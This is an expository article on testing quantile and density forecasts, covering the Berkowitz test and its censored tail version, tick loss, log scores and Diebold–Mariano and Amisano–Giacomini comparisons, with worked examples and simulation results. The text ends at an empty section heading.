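# Statistical tests of quantile and density forecasts: Berkowitz, Amisano–Giacomini and Diebold–Mariano, and how they perform in the tails

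## What are quantile and density forecasts, and what can be tested about them?

A density forecast gives a full probability distribution for a future outcome. A quantile forecast gives a single level that the outcome will stay below with a stated probability τ. The Bank of England publishes density forecasts of inflation, and meteorologists publish them for temperature and wind. Banks use a quantile forecast of their trading losses to set part of their capital.

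Only one outcome occurs on each date, and the true distribution is never observed, so quantile and density forecasts are evaluated over a long series of forecasts and outcomes. Berkowitz (1999), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, proposed an absolute test, which checks whether a single density forecast fits the outcomes. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a relative test, which checks whether two rival forecasts are equally accurate. Amisano and Giacomini (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, proposed a relative test for density forecasts in which the user can put extra weight on one region, such as a tail. One forecast can do better than another on a relative test even if neither fits the outcomes.

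### Distributions, quantiles and tails

Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow's stock-market volatility y, in percent per year, a log-normal distribution with a median of 15 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the logarithm. The distribution function F(x) is the forecast probability that volatility is at or below x, and the density f(x) is the slope of F. The τ-quantile q(τ) solves F(q) = τ. In this example, the 95% quantile is about 24.6 and the 99% quantile about 30.1. A density forecast implies a quantile forecast for every τ, but a single quantile forecast does not determine the rest of the distribution.

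If volatility then comes in at 27, it exceeds the 95% quantile but not the 99% quantile. The probability integral transform (PIT) locates the outcome more precisely. It is the forecast distribution function evaluated at the outcome, here F(27) = 0.975. Applying the inverse standard normal distribution function to the PIT gives the normal score, here 1.96. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) showed in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that the PITs of successive one-day forecasts are independent and uniform on (0,1) if the forecast densities are the true ones given the information available each day. This holds for almost any shape of distribution, even if the shape changes every day.

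The dangerous tail is the right one for volatility and the left one for returns, where the large losses lie. In finance, a tail quantile of returns or losses is called value-at-risk (VaR). Sign conventions vary. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, count losses as positive and look at τ close to one, while Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, uses returns directly and looks at their 1% to 10% quantiles. The 1% quantile of returns and the 99% quantile of losses differ only in sign.

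VaR is silent on how bad things get beyond it. A model can have the right rate of exceedances and still be badly wrong about their size, which is one of Berkowitz's complaints about tests that only count them. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average outcome beyond the quantile. For losses,

ES(τ) = 1/(1 − τ) · ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from τ to 1.

Bank supervisors use a 99% VaR and a 97.5% ES. Under a normal distribution the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. With heavier tails, the ES is larger.

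### Losses and scores

A loss function L(q, y) measures how badly a forecast q missed the outcome y, and it has to match the quantity being forecast. The 2009 paper *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* shows the effect of a mismatch by scoring three simulated forecasters over 100,000 forecasts. A "pessimist" scored best on absolute error and absolute percentage error, while an "optimist" scored best on relative error. Squared error would cause a similar problem in the volatility example. Its expected value is smallest at the mean, so a forecaster who correctly reported 24.6 as the 95% quantile would score worse on average than one who reported the mean, 15.7.

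A loss is consistent for a quantile if its expected value is smallest at the true quantile, and strictly consistent if it is smallest only there. The usual choice is the tick loss,

L(q, y) = (τ − 1{y ≤ q}) · (y − q),

where 1{y ≤ q} equals one if the outcome is at or below the forecast and zero otherwise. With τ = 0.95 and q = 24.6, an outcome of 27 costs 0.95 × 2.4 = 2.28. An outcome of 15 is four times as far away but costs only 0.05 × 9.6 = 0.48. To see why the lopsided weights lead to the quantile, raise q slightly. The expected loss changes at the rate F(q) − τ, with F now the true distribution function, so it falls as long as q lies below the true τ-quantile and rises once q has passed it.

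Replacing y − q in the tick loss with g(y) − g(q), for any strictly increasing g, gives another strictly consistent loss for a quantile, provided that the expectations exist. Bauer recalls Andrew Patton's result that two consistent losses may rank forecasts differently when the forecasts come from misspecified models. No loss is strictly consistent for ES alone, but some are for VaR and ES together.

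The counterpart of a loss for density forecasts is a scoring rule, which assigns a number to a forecast distribution and an outcome. The log score is log f(y), the logarithm of the forecast density f at the outcome y, and higher is better. Many papers reverse the sign and treat it as a penalty. In the example, the log score is −2.42 for an outcome of 15 and −4.93 for an outcome of 27.

A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecast is the true distribution. The log score passes in one line. If the true density is g, Jensen's inequality gives

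E[log f(y)] − E[log g(y)] = E[log(f(y)/g(y))] ≤ log E[f(y)/g(y)] ≤ log 1 = 0.

The expected log score of a forecast is lower than that of the true density by the Kullback–Leibler distance between the two densities. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, use this distance to treat the Berkowitz test and the comparison of densities in one framework. The obvious ways of restricting the log score to a tail can make it improper.

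Tick loss can also score a density forecast, by scoring the quantile that the density implies. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that any consistent loss becomes a proper scoring rule when applied to a density in this way. The rule based on tick loss is weak, since at the 95% level two densities with the same quantile receive the same score however much they differ elsewhere.

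### Fit and accuracy can come apart

*Calibeating* (2022) gives a simple example with two rain forecasters in a place where it rains every odd day and no even day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, and the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, meaning that each stated probability matches how often it rains on the days it is given, but only the first forecaster helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

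Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, built a version for densities. Each day's outcome is normal with variance 1 and a mean μₜ that is itself drawn from a standard normal distribution. The outcome can stand for rescaled log volatility, and μₜ for everything today's market reveals about tomorrow. An ideal forecaster knows μₜ and issues the true density. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μₜ and always issues the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. An "unfocused" forecaster mixes the true density with a copy shifted up or down by one. A fourth forecaster, taken from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks one of three wrong densities at random each day.

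Over 10,000 days the PIT histograms of all four forecasters were essentially flat, but the average log score was −1.41 for the ideal forecaster, −1.52 for Hamill's, −1.53 for the unfocused one and −1.75 for the climatological one. The climatological forecaster's central 90% intervals covered 90.7% of outcomes, but they were 4.65 wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster's. Ignoring μₜ lowers the expected log score by exactly ½ log 2, or about 0.35, per day, and no test of the climatological forecaster's PITs can detect this loss.

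That last result depends on μₜ being independent from day to day, but volatility tends to persist. When it does, a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution produces PITs that cluster over time. Diebold and colleagues simulated returns with persistent volatility and issued the long-run distribution as the forecast every day. The PIT histogram was almost perfect, but the autocorrelations revealed the dynamics that the forecast had ignored. An absolute test is therefore much stronger if it covers independence as well as uniformity, though it still cannot detect ignored information that leaves no trace in the PITs.

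Two forecasts can also both fail and still differ. Let the true density be standard normal, and compare two wrong ones adapted from Diebold and colleagues: forecast A has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, forecast B has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With enough data an absolute test will reject both. Which is better depends on the measure:

| | True density | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
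| Expected log score (higher is better) | −1.42 | −1.74 | −1.92 |
| 95% quantile | 1.64 | 3.29 | 2.64 |
| Expected tick loss at 95% (lower is better) | 0.103 | 0.165 | 0.134 |

Forecaster A does better on the log score, and forecaster B does better on tick loss. Both rankings are valid, so a Diebold–Mariano test on tick loss could contradict an Amisano–Giacomini test on the same two forecasters. Diebold and colleagues proved more generally that no ranking of two incorrect densities suits every user, although the correct density does.

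Real forecasts show the same split. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, evaluated one-day forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. Historical simulation, which takes the quantile of the past 250 trading days, was the only one of the three methods to pass their calibration test, but it had by far the worst average tick loss, 5.11. A model that uses prices from within the day (HAR) had the best, 4.02, followed closely by a standard volatility model (GARCH) at 4.09. They divide each method's average loss into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for distinguishing dangerous days from calm ones, and a constant. Historical simulation had a penalty of only 0.08 but a credit of only 0.54, compared with 0.27 and 1.83 for HAR.

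*High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) presents comparison as the natural next step once two VaR models have both passed validation. Following that order strictly would have excluded the two best forecasts in the S&P study before any comparison began. It seems safer to run both validation and comparison tests on every candidate, as *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) does over 1,800 days.

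### Null hypotheses, errors and samples

A statistical test rejects a null hypothesis when the data would be too surprising if it were true. In an absolute test, the null is that the forecast is correct. In a relative test, the null is equal predictive ability, which means that the loss differential (one forecast's loss minus the other's on the same date) has mean zero. A test's size is how often it rejects a true null, and its power is how often it rejects a false one.

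A 1996 supervisory rule illustrates both size and power. Berkowitz reports that the Basel committee decided to tolerate up to four exceedances of a 99% VaR in 250 trading days and to penalize five or more. If the VaR is right and exceedances are independent, five or more occur in 10.8% of years, which is the rule's size. If the VaR is seriously understated, so that losses exceed it on 2% of days instead of 1%, five or more occur in 56% of years, which is the rule's power against that error, and the model passes in the other 44%.

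A pass is therefore weak evidence that a model is correct. Nolde and Ziegel note that it could be read as proof only if the test's power were controlled, which is practically impossible because a model can be wrong in too many ways. *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* criticizes all three methods that US regulators had at the time on similar grounds. Relative tests call for the same caution, because a failure to reject may mean only that the sample was too short to tell the forecasts apart.

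Forecasts must be tested out of sample, on outcomes that come after the data used to produce them, because a model fitted to an outcome will look too good at predicting it. With a rolling window of m days, the forecaster estimates the model on days 1 to m and forecasts day m + 1, then re-estimates it on days 2 to m + 1 and forecasts day m + 2, and so on. With an expanding window, the forecaster keeps the old days when re-estimating, and with a fixed window, the forecaster estimates the model only once. Rolling windows adapt when markets change, but they give noisier estimates.

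One complication remains, and it affects the standard error. A relative test divides the average loss differential d̄ over n days by an estimate of its standard deviation. If the differentials were uncorrelated over time, the variance of √n · d̄ would be γ₀, the variance of a single day's differential. They often are correlated. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, names imperfect forecasts as the most obvious cause, and a model that reacts too slowly to a jump in volatility will indeed lose to its rival for many days in a row. The right quantity is the long-run variance,

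σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …),

where γₖ is the covariance between differentials k days apart. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 at one day and halves with each further day. Then σ² is three times γ₀, and a test that uses γ₀ with a nominal size of 5% in fact rejects a true null about 26% of the time. In practice σ² has to come from the data, usually as a weighted sum of the sample covariances at short lags.

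The table sets out the three tests in their basic forms. The reference distributions are large-sample approximations.

| Test | What it takes in | Null hypothesis | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz | Normal scores of one density forecast | The scores are standard normal and independent over time | Chi-square with 3 degrees of freedom |
| Diebold–Mariano | Losses of two forecasts, such as the tick losses of two quantile forecasts | The loss differential has mean zero | Standard normal |
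| Amisano–Giacomini | Log scores of two density forecasts, with weights chosen by the user | The weighted difference in log scores has mean zero | Standard normal |

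## How does the Berkowitz test check a whole density forecast?

The Berkowitz test converts each outcome into a normal score and checks whether the scores behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It does not use the true densities.

### Why correct forecasts give uniform, independent PITs

Take a single day first. If the forecast distribution function F is the true one, and is continuous and increasing, then for any u between 0 and 1

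P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u,

which is the distribution function of a uniform variable. If the forecast density is f but the true density is g, the PIT has density g(y)/f(y) at the point y = F⁻¹(u). The PITs therefore bunch in the regions to which the forecaster gave too little probability.

If the forecasts are right, the PITs are also independent. In 1952 the statistician Murray Rosenblatt showed that dependent variables become independent uniform ones when each is put through its distribution function given the variables before it. One-day density forecasts already have this form, because each is a distribution for tomorrow given the past. If they are right, tomorrow's PIT is uniform whatever has happened up to today, so it is independent of the earlier PITs.

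Diebold and colleagues built a graphical method on this result. They draw a histogram of the PITs, then plot the autocorrelations of the PITs' deviations from their mean and of the squares, cubes and fourth powers of those deviations. They preferred graphs to a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test because a rejection doesn't show what is wrong with the forecast. That test measures only the largest gap between the observed distribution of the PITs and the uniform one. In the simulation mentioned earlier, they also tried forecasting a standard normal distribution every day. This time the histogram was wrong as well, with a hump in the middle and a wing at each end, because more returns fell very close to zero or very far from it than the forecast implied.

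### From PITs to normal scores

Berkowitz wanted a formal test that would work in the short samples that banks have. One existing test, which used the largest distance between the PITs' distribution and the uniform distribution, needed about 1,000 observations. Another checked whether the PITs average one half, and Berkowitz proved that it has no power against a forecast that is symmetric around the right mean but too thin in the tails.

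The solution, which Berkowitz proposed in 1999 and published in *Testing Density Forecasts, With Applications to Risk Management* (2001), was to turn the PITs into normal scores,

z = Φ⁻¹(F(y)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the log-normal volatility forecast with a median of 15, this is just (log y − log 15)/0.3. The step loses no information, because it is reversible, and it makes the likelihood methods for normal data available. It also preserves errors in the tails: the true density of z is φ(z) · g(y)/f(y), where φ is the standard normal density, so outcomes with fatter tails than the forecast produce scores with fatter tails than the normal.

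Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, points out that a computer may round a PIT very close to 1 to exactly 1, which makes the normal score infinite. In double precision this happens when the outcome is a little over eight standard deviations above the mean of a normal forecast. The problem is much milder near 0, because computers store small numbers more accurately. For volatility or losses, where the right tail matters most, it is safer to compute the probability of exceeding the outcome, apply Φ⁻¹ to that, and reverse the sign.

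### The test statistic

Berkowitz fits a first-order autoregression to the scores,

zₜ − μ = ρ(zₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ,

where the εₜ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance σ². A correct forecast implies μ = 0, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0. The log-likelihood of n scores is

L(μ, σ², ρ) = −½ log(2πσ²/(1 − ρ²)) − (1 − ρ²)(z₁ − μ)²/(2σ²) − ½(n − 1) log(2πσ²) − Σ (zₜ − μ − ρ(zₜ₋₁ − μ))²/(2σ²),

with the sum running from t = 2 to n. The first two terms belong to the first score, which has no predecessor. The test compares the best-fitting values, marked with hats, to the values that a correct forecast implies:

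LR = 2[L(μ̂, σ̂², ρ̂) − L(0, 1, 0)].

If the forecast is correct, LR has approximately a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each restriction. The test rejects at the 5% level when LR exceeds 7.81.

Another version tests independence alone. It compares the best fit with the best fit that has ρ = 0, leaving the mean and variance free. It has one degree of freedom and a 5% critical value of 3.84.

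Berkowitz tried the joint test on simulated portfolios of call options. With 100 observations, it had an 88% rejection rate for a model that treated option values as linear in the stock price. A test that counts exceedances of the 95% VaR never rejected that model in samples of this size. The joint test rejected a more accurate quadratic approximation 49% of the time. It also rejected the correct model too often, in 6.6% to 11% of simulations depending on the sample size, so part of its apparent power comes from excess rejections.

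### A worked example

Suppose that 250 daily scores have mean m = 0.1, variance v = 1.3 and first autocorrelation ρ = 0.05. The residual variance of the fitted autoregression is then v(1 − ρ²). Ignoring small effects from the first observation, the statistic reduces to

LR ≈ n[m² + v − 1 − log v − log(1 − ρ²)] = 250 × (0.0100 + 0.0376 + 0.0025) ≈ 12.5.

This is well above 7.81, with a p-value of about 0.006. The variance contributes 9.4 of the total, the mean 2.5 and the autocorrelation 0.6. The autocorrelation term is also the independence-only statistic, and it is far below its critical value of 3.84. The forecasts therefore have the wrong width, but there is little sign of neglected dynamics in their level.

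A variance above 1 means that outcomes land further out in the forecast distributions than they should, so the forecasts are too narrow and understate risk. If the forecasts are normal, the true standard deviation is √1.3 = 1.14 times the stated one. If the scores are also normal, with a mean of 0.1, then 2.5% of outcomes fall above the 99% quantile forecast instead of 1%. A variance below 1 means the forecasts are too wide. A positive mean shows that outcomes tend to be higher than forecast, so volatility forecasts again understate risk.

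The formula also shows how large an error must be for the test to reject. With 250 scores and the other two terms at zero, the test rejects if the sample variance is above 1.27 or below 0.77, if the sample mean is more than 0.18 from zero, or if the sample autocorrelation is more than about 0.18 from zero. Sample values vary by chance, so the test can miss a true error beyond these limits. If the true variance of the scores is 1.3 and nothing else is wrong, the test rejects roughly 70% of the time with 250 scores but only about 35% of the time with 100. Berkowitz's 88% rejection rate with 100 observations was for a much cruder error.

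The statistic does not show whether the excess variance comes from the extremes or from a general spread. Users who care about only one tail can use a censored version of the test.

### The statistic as a distance from the truth

Changing variables from y to z multiplies the true density and the forecast density by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same:

log g(y) − log f(y) = log p(z) − log φ(z),

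where p is the true density of the score. The expected value of the left side is the Kullback–Leibler distance between the true density and the forecast. Estimating it directly would require the unknown g. On the right side the benchmark φ is known, and only p needs estimating.

Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, use this to show that the Berkowitz statistic equals 2n times an estimate of the distance, with the fitted autoregression used in place of p. In the worked example, the estimate is 12.5/500 = 0.025 per day. The estimate would be positive even for a perfect forecast, because freeing the parameters always improves the fit a little. With three parameters and 250 days, it would average about 0.006.

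Mitchell and Hall conclude that all the usual tests on PITs or normal scores test whether this distance is zero. That is right only if p is the density of the score given everything known the day before. The Berkowitz test uses only earlier scores, so for the climatological forecaster of the previous section the estimated distance is zero apart from sampling noise. In large samples the Berkowitz estimate is best read as a lower bound, because it measures only the part of the distance that a normal autoregression can express.

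### Errors that the test misses

If the scores have mean 0, variance 1 and no first-order autocorrelation, the test has essentially no power, whatever else is wrong with them. De Raaij and Raunig (2002), in *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests*, showed that common risk models produce such scores. They simulated returns with persistent volatility and fat-tailed shocks (a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom) and evaluated three wrong forecasts: a normal distribution with the right volatility each day, the same normal distribution every day, and the long-run distribution of returns, which is roughly what historical simulation with a long window produces.

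The two added tests are the Jarque–Bera test, which checks the scores for skewness and fat tails, and the ARCH test, which checks for a relation between today's squared score and the previous five. The table gives rejection rates at a nominal 5% level, with ranges covering samples of 500 to 4,000 days.

| Forecast | Berkowitz | Jarque–Bera | ARCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right volatility, normal shape | 2.0–2.6% | 99–100% | 3.9–4.5% |
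| Same normal distribution every day | 3.0–4.1% | 99–100% | 26–93% |
| Long-run distribution every day | 2.4–2.7% | 0% | 32–99% |

The Berkowitz test rejected these wrong forecasts less often than it should reject a correct one, and more data did not help. An extended version with two lags of the score and of its square rejected them at most 16% of the time.

The result in the first row arises because, when the forecast is normal, the score is the return minus its forecast mean, divided by its forecast standard deviation. If both are right, the scores have mean 0 and variance 1 however fat their tails are. But the normal forecast is wrong in the tails, which matter most for risk. With shocks like those in the simulation, the true 99% quantile is 2.61 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.33 under the normal. At 99.9% it is 4.57 compared with 3.09, so the normal forecast understates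 the quantile by about a third.

The same thing happened with 1,000 days of S&P 500 returns from April 1998 to February 2002. De Raaij and Raunig forecast the returns with a normal distribution whose variance was averaged over the past 250 days. The Berkowitz test did not reject these forecasts (p = 0.75), but both added checks did (p < 0.001 for each). A GARCH model with t-distributed shocks passed all three tests.

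Knüppel notes that when the forecast is not normal, an error in its skewness or tails usually shifts the mean or variance of the scores, even if the forecast's own mean and variance are correct. The Berkowitz test can then detect the error, though tests that use higher moments tend to have more power.

The simplest remedy is to add a normality test, which Kevin Dowd proposed in 2004. The documentation of a function in the statistical language R by Ghalanos, in *BerkowitzTest*, cites Dowd and reports the Jarque–Bera statistic next to the likelihood ratio. That statistic is

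JB = (n/6)[S² + (K − 3)²/4],

where S is the skewness of the scores and K their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. The 5% critical value is 5.99. Dowd's check would catch the first two forecasts in the table but not the third, whose scores are normal when pooled and merely arrive in the wrong order. An ARCH test on the scores is needed as well. Running three tests at 5% each raises the chance of at least one false rejection to as much as 15%, so a user who wants an overall level of 5% should lower the level of each.

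Bao and colleagues instead include the shape of the distribution in the likelihood ratio test. They replace the normal density of the shocks εₜ with a normal density multiplied by the square of a polynomial and rescaled to integrate to one. With K polynomial terms and L lags, the test has K + L + 2 degrees of freedom. It can now detect skewness and fat tails, but the lags still describe only the mean of the scores, so the test does not model volatility clustering directly.

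Li and Andersson drop the autoregression. They describe *A likelihood ratio and Markov chain based method to evaluate density forecasting* (2014) as an extension of Peter Christoffersen's test for interval forecasts. Christoffersen's test checks whether outcomes fall inside an interval at the right rate, and whether a hit today changes the chance of one tomorrow. To extend this to a whole density, one can divide the PITs into k equal bins and count the moves from each bin to the next. Under the null, every bin has probability 1/k regardless of the previous bin. Volatility clustering would show up as extreme bins following extreme bins more often than the null implies.

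In simulations for the published version, *A Likelihood Ratio and Markov Chain-Based Method to Evaluate Density Forecasting* (2019), Li and Andersson found that their test had very high power against both dependence and wrong distributions. It had only slightly less power than the Berkowitz test even when the scores followed the autoregression that Berkowitz assumes. The choice of bins still matters in short samples, because ten bins allow 100 different moves from one day's bin to the next, and 250 days supply an average of only 2.5 observations of each.

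### Estimated parameters

The chi-square critical value is valid only if the forecast densities are exactly right, but most forecasters estimate their models. Suppose outcomes are independent and normal with variance 1, and a forecaster who knows this estimates the mean once from 250 days and then issues forecasts for the next 250. The error in the estimated mean shifts every score by the same amount. The average score then has twice the variance that the test assumes, and the test rejects about 12% of the time instead of 5%, although the forecaster chose the right model. More data does not remove this distortion if the estimation and evaluation samples grow at the same rate, because it disappears only when the estimation sample becomes much longer than the evaluation sample.

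These rejections are mistakes under the null hypothesis that the model would be right with ideal parameter values, so testing that null requires a corrected critical value. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, test a different null, that the forecast is correct as issued, including its estimation error. They prove that under this null the one-step scores are independent and standard normal, so the Berkowitz test needs no correction. This null is also the only one that can be tested when the model is undisclosed, as with surveys of professional forecasters and most central bank forecasts.

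This null seems right for anyone who has to use the forecasts, but it is demanding. To make it hold in their simulations, Rossi and Sekhposyan had to add a term to the data that exactly offset the forecaster's estimation error. Real data contain no such term, so the test should reject nearly any estimated model if the evaluation sample is long enough. For a model that passes the other checks, the estimated distance is then more informative than the p-value.

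### Forecasts several periods ahead

Forecasts made more than one period ahead cover overlapping periods. Knüppel gives the example of a January forecast of July inflation and a February forecast of August inflation. A surprise in the spring affects both outcomes, so the two scores are correlated even if both forecasts are perfect. For forecasts h periods ahead, the scores of correct forecasts can be correlated up to h − 1 periods apart, and the usual Berkowitz test will reject good forecasts because of this correlation.

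Many applied researchers therefore stop testing whether ρ is zero and use

2[L(μ̂, σ̂², ρ̂) − L(0, 1 − ρ̂², ρ̂)],

which tests only for mean 0 and overall variance 1, with two degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 5.99. This still assumes that the correlation of the scores fades geometrically, as in a first-order autoregression, whereas for correct forecasts it should stop after h − 1 periods. The size can therefore be wrong even in very large samples. In one of Knüppel's simulations of two-step forecasts it settled at 2.3% instead of 5%.

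Knüppel's alternative test uses rescaled PITs, y = √12 · (u − ½), which have mean 0 and variance 1 if the forecast is correct. The averages of y, y², y³ and y⁴ should then be close to 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. The test statistic is n · D′Ω⁻¹D, where D is the vector of the four deviations from these values and Ω estimates their long-run covariance matrix. If the forecast is correct, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom. The test allows for general forms of correlation and detects errors in the density's shape. The same approach works badly with normal scores, where four-moment tests on 200 observations rejected correct forecasts 13% to 35% of the time. With rescaled PITs, and odd and even moments treated separately, the rate was at most about 7%.

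Rossi and Sekhposyan account for overlapping forecasts with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, simulating its critical values from the estimated correlation of the PITs. The test rejects correct forecasts slightly too often, mainly in small samples. An older approach splits the forecasts into h non-overlapping series and tests each at the 5%/h level, which limits false rejections but reduces power.

The tests have little power when scores are strongly correlated. In Knüppel's simulations with 50 observations and an autocorrelation of 0.9, the most powerful test against a forecast mean half a standard deviation too low was the two-degree-of-freedom Berkowitz variant, which detected the error in only 11% of samples.

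## How is the Berkowitz test confined to one tail?

The full-density test can miss a badly wrong tail if the scores as a whole have the right mean and variance. The tail version keeps the exact value of each score beyond a cut-off and records the others only as falling outside the tail.

### The censored likelihood

Take the right tail and let p be the probability that the forecast assigns to it. In normal-score units the cut-off is

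c = Φ⁻¹(1 − p),

which is 1.28 for p = 10%, 1.64 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. A score above c is the same thing as an exceedance of that day's (1 − p) quantile forecast.

Suppose the scores are independent and normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A score above c enters the likelihood with its normal density. Any other score enters only with the probability of landing at or below c, which is Φ((c − μ)/σ). If x of the n scores lie above c, the log-likelihood is

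L(μ, σ) = Σ log[φ((zₜ − μ)/σ)/σ] + (n − x) log Φ((c − μ)/σ),

where the sum runs over the x exceedances. Statisticians call this a censored likelihood. A correct forecast implies μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the statistic is

LR = 2[L(μ̂, σ̂) − L(0, 1)].

If the forecast is correct, the likelihood-ratio statistic has approximately a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the test rejects the forecast at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 5.99.

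For the left tail, the cut-off is c = Φ⁻¹(p). Scores below c enter the likelihood with their density, and the others with probability 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ). Reversing the sign of every score and using the right-tail formula gives the same result. The R function documented by Ghalanos sets its tail by a quantile level that defaults to 5%, which suits returns. For volatility or losses, reversing the signs first lets the function test the right tail.

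### What the sizes add to the count

The standard alternative is the coverage test that the economist Paul Kupiec published in 1995. It compares the number of exceedances with the number expected:

LR = 2[x log(x/(np)) + (n − x) log((n − x)/(n(1 − p)))],

with one degree of freedom and a 5% critical value of 3.84. With 250 days and p = 5%, it expects 12.5 exceedances and rejects if there are 6 or fewer, or 20 or more.

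The censored likelihood contains this count. Write π for the probability 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ) of landing in the tail. Then

L(μ, σ) = [x log π + (n − x) log(1 − π)] + Σ log[φ((zₜ − μ)/σ)/(σπ)].

The bracket is the likelihood that Kupiec's test uses. The sum is the likelihood of the tail scores given that they are in the tail, and it measures how far each score falls into the tail. Berkowitz's 1999 draft used only the sum, a truncated likelihood that discards the number of scores in the tail. The censored version uses both parts.

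Two invented samples of 250 days show the difference. Sample A has 12 exceedances, from 1.67 to 2.87, spaced as expected in a standard normal tail. Sample B also has 12, each twice as far beyond the cut-off as its counterpart in sample A.

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedances | 12 | 12 |
| Average score of the exceedances | 2.05 | 2.46 |
| Largest score | 2.87 | 4.09 |
| Kupiec statistic (critical value 3.84) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
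| Censored Berkowitz statistic (critical value 5.99) | 0.03 | 9.9 |

If every forecast were the log-normal distribution with a median of 15, volatility on the worst day would be 35 in sample A and 51 in sample B. The coverage test gives the same result for both samples, but the tail test rejects the forecasts in sample B with a p-value of 0.007.

The fitted values for sample B are μ̂ = −1.60 and σ̂ = 1.95. They describe the normal curve that best fits the tail alone. Unlike estimates from the full-density test, they should not be read as errors in the forecast's center and width, so the negative μ̂ does not mean that the forecasts were too high on average.

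All the information about how large the exceedances are comes from about 12 scores. Their average distance beyond the cut-off has a standard error of roughly a quarter of its expected value, so the test detects only large errors. If the number of exceedances in sample A stays the same, they have to reach about 76% further beyond the cut-off before the test rejects. At p = 1% there would be only two or three exceedances.

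### Evidence on power

The tail test should help most when a normal forecast has the right variance but the true distribution has fat tails, an error that the full-density test missed in the simulations by de Raaij and Raunig. Gordy and McNeil (2017), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, simulated the same error over 750 independent days, drawing outcomes from a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. Their tail test rejected the normal forecast 57.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% for a test that counts exceedances of the 99% quantile.

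Their test is closely related to the censored one, but it uses the slope of the likelihood at μ = 0 and σ = 1 instead of the likelihood ratio, and it treats all outcomes beyond the 99.5% quantile alike. They found that such score tests have about the same power as likelihood-ratio tests and stay closer to the nominal size, with both 250 and 750 days of data. That seems a good reason to prefer the score version where software for it is available.

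Having two parameters matters here because the forecast errs in opposite directions at different points in the tail. With the fat-tailed outcomes, 4.4% of days exceed the 95% quantile forecast, which overstates the risk, and 1.5% exceed the 99% forecast, which understates it. When Gordy and McNeil averaged exceedances over all levels from 95% to 99.5% with equal weights, the two errors largely cancelled and the rejection rate fell to 6.4%. A count at the 95% level alone would suggest that the forecast was slightly too cautious.

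Berkowitz's simulations gave mixed results. In the option example with 100 observations and a 5% cut-off, the truncated test rejected the quadratic approximation 59% of the time, compared with 49% for the full-density test. It rejected the correct model in 4% to 7% of samples, depending on their length. But when volatility varied randomly and the model held it constant, the full-density test did better, rejecting the model 46% of the time with 250 observations. Berkowitz also reports a 65% rejection rate for a 1% cut-off with 100 observations. This result deserves little weight because a correct model produces one exceedance on average in such a sample, and a truncated normal with two free parameters can fit a single score arbitrarily well.

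### Ten years of credit losses

Data are scarcest for credit portfolios, where a bank may have one loss figure per year. Frerichs and Löffler (2003) asked in *Evaluating credit risk models using loss density forecasts* whether ten annual losses are enough to detect a wrong model. They simulated 10,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default per year. A borrower defaulted when its asset value fell below a threshold, and the correlation between borrowers' asset values was 5%. They tested models with one wrong assumption each, at a nominal significance level of 10%.

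| Model tested | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Correct model | 12% |
| Asset correlation of 10% | 43% |
| Asset correlation of 20% | 97% |
| Asset correlation of 20%, five years of data | 74% |
| Asset correlation of 20%, 1,000 borrowers | 92% |
| Default probability of 1.6% | 74% |

These errors are large in money terms. With a correlation of 20%, the 99% quantile of defaults is 753 instead of 321. A check of VaR alone could not reject this overcautious model. Even a correct model has about a 35% chance of going ten years without exceeding its 90% VaR, so a record with no exceedances over that period is not unusual enough to reject a model.

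Frerichs and Löffler therefore recommend the full-density version of the Berkowitz test over VaR checks. They warn that a short history may contain no extreme losses for the censored version to use. With a 5% cut-off, about 60% of ten-year histories from a correct model would contain no exceedance. They argue that errors in the tail usually show up elsewhere in the distribution too, since a higher default correlation makes both very small and catastrophic losses more likely.

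That argument holds when one parameter governs both the tail and the rest of the distribution, as the asset correlation does here, but it fails for the fat-tailed returns above. Aggregation can also hide errors. When half the borrowers had a correlation of 2% and the other half 9%, the test rejected a uniform correlation of 5% in only 12% of histories. Testing the two halves jointly raised the rejection rate to 96%.

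### Illiquidity at Risk

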